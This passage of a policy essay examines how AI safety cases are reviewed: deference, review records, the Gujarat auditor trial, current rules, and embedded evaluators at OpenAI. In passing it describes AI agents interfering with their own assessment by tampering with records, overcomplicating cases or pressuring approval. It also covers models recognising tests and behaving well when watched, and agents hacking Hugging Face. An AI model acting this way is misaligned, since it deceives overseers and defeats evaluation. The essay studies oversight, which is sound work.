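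Nobody can understand every part of a large safety case, so the method allows "warranted deference". The decision-maker may rely on someone else for a part of the case, but must understand that part's role in the argument and explain why the other person deserves trust. The inspector's reliance on the auditor for claim 2 would not qualify, since the inspector didn't know what the auditor had concluded. QinetiQ's representative at the Nimrod handover, who had not read the reports, would have had trouble with almost every question.

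Decision-makers also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. An inspector may not know how the monitoring software works internally, which may be harmless if only its measured performance matters. An inspector who doesn't know how anyone measured the performance would have reason to find out, rely on someone with good grounds, or refuse to decide. Decision-makers who still feel uneasy should look for the cause and treat the unease as a defeater if it persists.

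The main trial of the method was a role-play. Four people, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, spent twelve weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team began with Google DeepMind's scheming case and found it little help to a customer, partly because it relies on oversight inside Google that RobotCorp wouldn't be buying.

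The team then changed almost everything in the case, limiting the agent to product developers, adding controls, and replacing the decision to deploy with a decision to invest in more controls and evidence. Comparing the case with British guidance on human insiders showed that it had missed the risk of the AI influencing employees. The team's list of defeaters is also a good example of honest record-keeping. It shows that 17 of the 18 were still unresolved in some form, with six of those rated high for at least part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues note that an unresolved defeater shows where more work is needed and doesn't mean that the case will fail.

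They take all this as evidence that the method improves the engineering. The method may well have helped, but the trial had no comparison team, and a competent team using ordinary safety engineering might have made many of the same changes. The people who tried the method had also helped to develop it. Much of the evidence for the new controls didn't exist yet, so they could not assess how much confidence the case deserved.

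In the second trial, they sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that building superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. No particular system exists to measure, so the argument must rest on theory and indirect evidence. They found they could still use the method to identify which parts of the argument had less support. This trial was a thought exercise, so it is weaker evidence than the role-play.

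Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all four objects and five capabilities, but they did not try them on decision-makers. It isn't yet known whether busy executives could complete the tests, whether two examiners would give the same marks, or whether people who pass make better decisions. Writing the tests made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had spent weeks on. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how to judge long chains of deference, such as a chief executive relying on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

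### What if the record is missing or misleading?

If no one objected to a claim in writing, the reviewers may have thought it obvious, discussed it in person, or never read it. The examiner should record the reason as missing and ask the reviewers, rather than assume the best or the worst. Other documents may also help explain the gap. For example, if a claim is weaker in version 3 than in version 2, that suggests someone objected to the earlier wording, even if no comment survives.

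People who know an auditor will read the record may also write it for the auditor. They can have the real argument by phone and then produce a neat exchange of doubts and replies, which AI makes easy to write. Navaie suggests publishing a digital fingerprint of each important file, so that anyone can detect a later change. A company then couldn't delete the auditor's doubt from version 2 without detection. Fingerprints wouldn't help if the auditor never wrote the doubt down, or if the record was misleading from the start.

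A review record is also harder to examine when an AI agent works inside the company, because the agent might be able to alter it. Barrett and colleagues list ways such an agent could interfere with its own assessment, such as making the case too complicated for anyone to follow or creating pressure to approve it. The examiner therefore needs to know whether Model M had access to the review files or helped write them.

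Some of the record will be confidential for good reasons. For example, a defeater that describes how to get past the monitors would be useful to an attacker. Navaie proposes that a committee keep a public log of everything it withholds, with the reason, who may see it and when to reconsider. Outsiders could then count the withheld items but not judge whether the hidden doubts were serious, so somebody independent would still have to read them.

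Keeping every comment may also make reviewers less candid. An employee may not write "I don't think we understand this model" if they expect a court or a newspaper to read it, and American states have already sued OpenAI. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording a reviewer's expertise instead of their name, which protects people in a large organisation but not on a panel of three. A company could instead let the panel talk off the record, provided that each reviewer writes down a verdict and a reason beforehand and explains any change afterwards. The board would have no record of the conversation, but it could still see that the auditor had changed their verdict on claim 2 and the reason they gave.

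## What makes a reviewer's agreement worth having?

A review record can show how the auditor of Model M reached a verdict. How much that verdict is worth depends largely on decisions that somebody made before the review began, such as who would choose and pay the auditor and which files the auditor could open. An approval tells a board most when the reviewer:

- could have refused it;
- could see enough to find a fault;
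- formed a view separately from the other reviewers;
- did not depend on approving for income;
- could publish a dissent.

Suppose a safety case has one serious fault. The auditor has a 70% chance of seeing the relevant evidence, an 80% chance of then recognising the fault, and a 90% chance of reporting it if they do. The chance that the auditor objects is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. If the auditor were certain to report a fault they recognised, this would rise only to 56%, while if they were certain to see the relevant evidence, it would rise to 72%. In this example, a board should worry more about the auditor's access than about their honesty, but with different numbers the reverse could be true.

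Separate judgement matters when there are several reviewers, which is why Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors. The right to publish lets outsiders learn something from a reviewer's silence, though it doesn't help anyone find the fault. If the company can suppress bad reports, the public will see only good ones, whatever the reviewers found.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence about paying reviewers comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many highly polluting plants must send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when plants can't choose their auditor.

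Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At those prices, some auditors had presumably not taken all the measurements, despite rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

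The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
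- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system the figure was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems. The improvement therefore came from changing how plants got their auditors and how the auditors were paid and checked, rather than from finding more honest firms.

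The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties.

If half of all readings were actually above the limit and auditors always passed the other half, a pass under the old system would raise the probability that a reading was within the limit from 50% to only 63%, because auditors would also have passed 58% of the bad readings. Under the new system, they would have passed 12% of the bad readings, and a pass would raise the probability to 89%.

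Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system.

### How far does the trial carry over to AI?

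The trial is a good reason to be wary of any reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays, but its remedy would be harder to apply to safety cases. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and find out which auditors were accurate. A regulator could similarly rerun Model M's forty practice break-ins, which would catch an auditor who skipped them or made up the results, but not a model that recognises the tests. A premise such as "severe harm requires stealth" can't be checked this way, because there is no measurement to repeat.

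The trial also had 42 audit firms in its first year, and each visit took an auditor only about a day. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they may need months inside the company. If only three are qualified, random assignment changes less, because each expects to review the same developers again.

Access matters more than money to some AI evaluators. METR takes no payment from developers, so paying it from a central pool wouldn't remove its main incentive to stay on good terms with them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that free computing and work on unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". To get the effect of Gujarat's central pool, an AI regulator would have to guarantee evaluators access as well as income.

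The plants in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them. Duflo and colleagues matched 8,627 of the regulator's inspections to 4,269 later actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. A more honest AI audit may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it.

In the trial, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. AI testing has a similar weakness, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Unannounced checks on ordinary use would help with both problems. For a model, these could include reviewing a random sample of its real sessions inside the company.

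### What do the current rules require?

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a company that signs the safety chapter commits to having qualified independent evaluators test its models that pose systemic risk. The company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

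Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. This may explain why descriptions of the European position differ. According to NPR, the EU recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it, while Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say the Code requires it in some scenarios. Of the five conditions, the Code does best on access, since evaluators are supposed to get adequate time and information, but the company still appoints them.

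American rules are looser. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. A register would help a board identify an auditor, but certification doesn't guarantee reliable audits, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed.

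On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That phrase does not specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see or who controls publication.

The conditions reviewers work under affect what their agreement is worth. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. In June 2026, METR evaluated another OpenAI model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post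 about the evaluation (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers at least know not to take the absence of harsher criticism as reassurance.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

### Embedded evaluators

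Some companies have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. An outsider who tests only the finished model, shortly before release, can't see the model misbehave during training or internal use, or see how well the company's monitors work. The model may also recognise the tests by then.

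In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the terms OpenAI proposed ten days later, which included time to fix problems before assessors published them. OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November.

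| Evaluator | Work | Limit on access or independence |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Embedded evaluation, with access like an employee's | It also has a business deal to promote Anthropic's tools. |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to. |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. |
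| Transluce, at OpenAI | A six-week review of the company's alignment tests, from early December | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Interpretability work on training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new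 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both her complaint and OpenAI's reply.

An evaluator who can speak only to approved employees may miss the person who has noticed a problem. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest people to interview. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps to this agreement, because a damaging training log could also be commercially sensitive.

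Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate, and that it approves members of some teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The objection about scope is fair. Screening staff is easier to defend, since a company has to know who has access to its unreleased models. Transluce says that OpenAI may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It would be more worrying if OpenAI started rejecting people who had criticised it.

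The terms protect the right to dissent better than those METR had in June. Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment from OpenAI. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". These disclosures can't show what was in a withheld file, but they stop the company from presenting a partial review as complete.

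According to a passage thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Independence also depends on more than contract terms. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a reason to be agreeable even if it worked for free.

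By December there were doubts about whether the largest pilot could settle the questions it was set up to study. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. An inconclusive report might still be useful, but a board would have to treat it as a gap in the evidence, not as mild approval.

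### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July.

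Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they consider the official reasons a pretext.

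OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had also found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

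Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. It might have good legal reasons not to. The signed November agreements are evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, though Korbak thinks the company is quietly retreating from the access it promised.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make the remaining staff more cautious with evaluators. An engineer who knows that a colleague lost his job after dealing with METR, but not why, will probably say less than the rules allow. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls this a key early test of whether OpenAI means to repair the damage. Clear rules would help its evaluators whichever account of the dismissals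 is true.

### Should auditors compete for clients?

If governments lack the expertise to review safety cases themselves, they could license private organisations to do it. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom promotes another. In both, elected governments decide what outcomes developers must achieve, and licensed verifiers work out how to test for them. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests, and a verifier whose standards fell could lose its licence.

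In Fathom's version, developers choose whether to take part, and those who do gain some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan, giving certified developers a defence against some claims for injury.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that verifiers would compete on speed and cost. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. The government certified the agencies, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away, while a stricter agency would have lost business immediately. An AI verifier that demanded six months of testing would likewise lose clients to one that demanded two weeks.

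The evidence from Gujarat supports Scholl on this point. Auditors there could also lose their licences, yet plants paid them for favourable reports. A licence does little to keep reviewers honest unless somebody regularly checks their work.

One possible remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie proposed that AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million each, to a fund run by an independent nonprofit that would select and pay the auditors. The fund would have to withstand pressure from its contributors, though, because companies that give voluntarily can stop if they dislike the results.

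Scholl thinks assigning verifiers at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. But in Gujarat the auditors couldn't compete for plants and could still earn more by being accurate. An AI fund could also reward accuracy, for example by paying more to verifiers who find planted faults or whose predictions about a model turn out to be right. These would be cruder checks than repeating a pollution reading, and they would work badly for rare disasters, where a careless verifier might look accurate for years.

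### Access or distance?

A reviewer who works inside a company for months learns more than an outsider, but also makes friends, gets used to the company's assumptions and may hope for a job there. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. The trial shows that better incentives can make auditors more honest. But those auditors spent only a few days a year at each plant, so we can infer little from it about reviewers who share an office with the developer.

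A reviewer can also be too distant to examine the evidence well. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack were initially limited to two days on site and had six in all. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Suppose a distant reviewer can find 40% of the serious faults in safety cases and reports them all, while an embedded reviewer can find 90% but, out of loyalty or caution, keeps quiet about a third of those. The embedded reviewer still reports more faults (60%), and would have to suppress over half of their findings before the distant reviewer did better. If both reviewed each case and their failures to report faults were independent, together they would leave 24% of the faults unreported. These figures are invented, but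 they suggest that a moderate loss of independence can be worth accepting for much better access, provided a distant reviewer also examines the case.

Embedded evaluators could collect the evidence, and people who have never worked with the company could decide what it shows. Transluce's pilot partly allows for this, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report. But the committee belongs to the foundation behind the company, so a regulator would be more independent. Rotating evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they can join the company would also help. OpenAI's protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.
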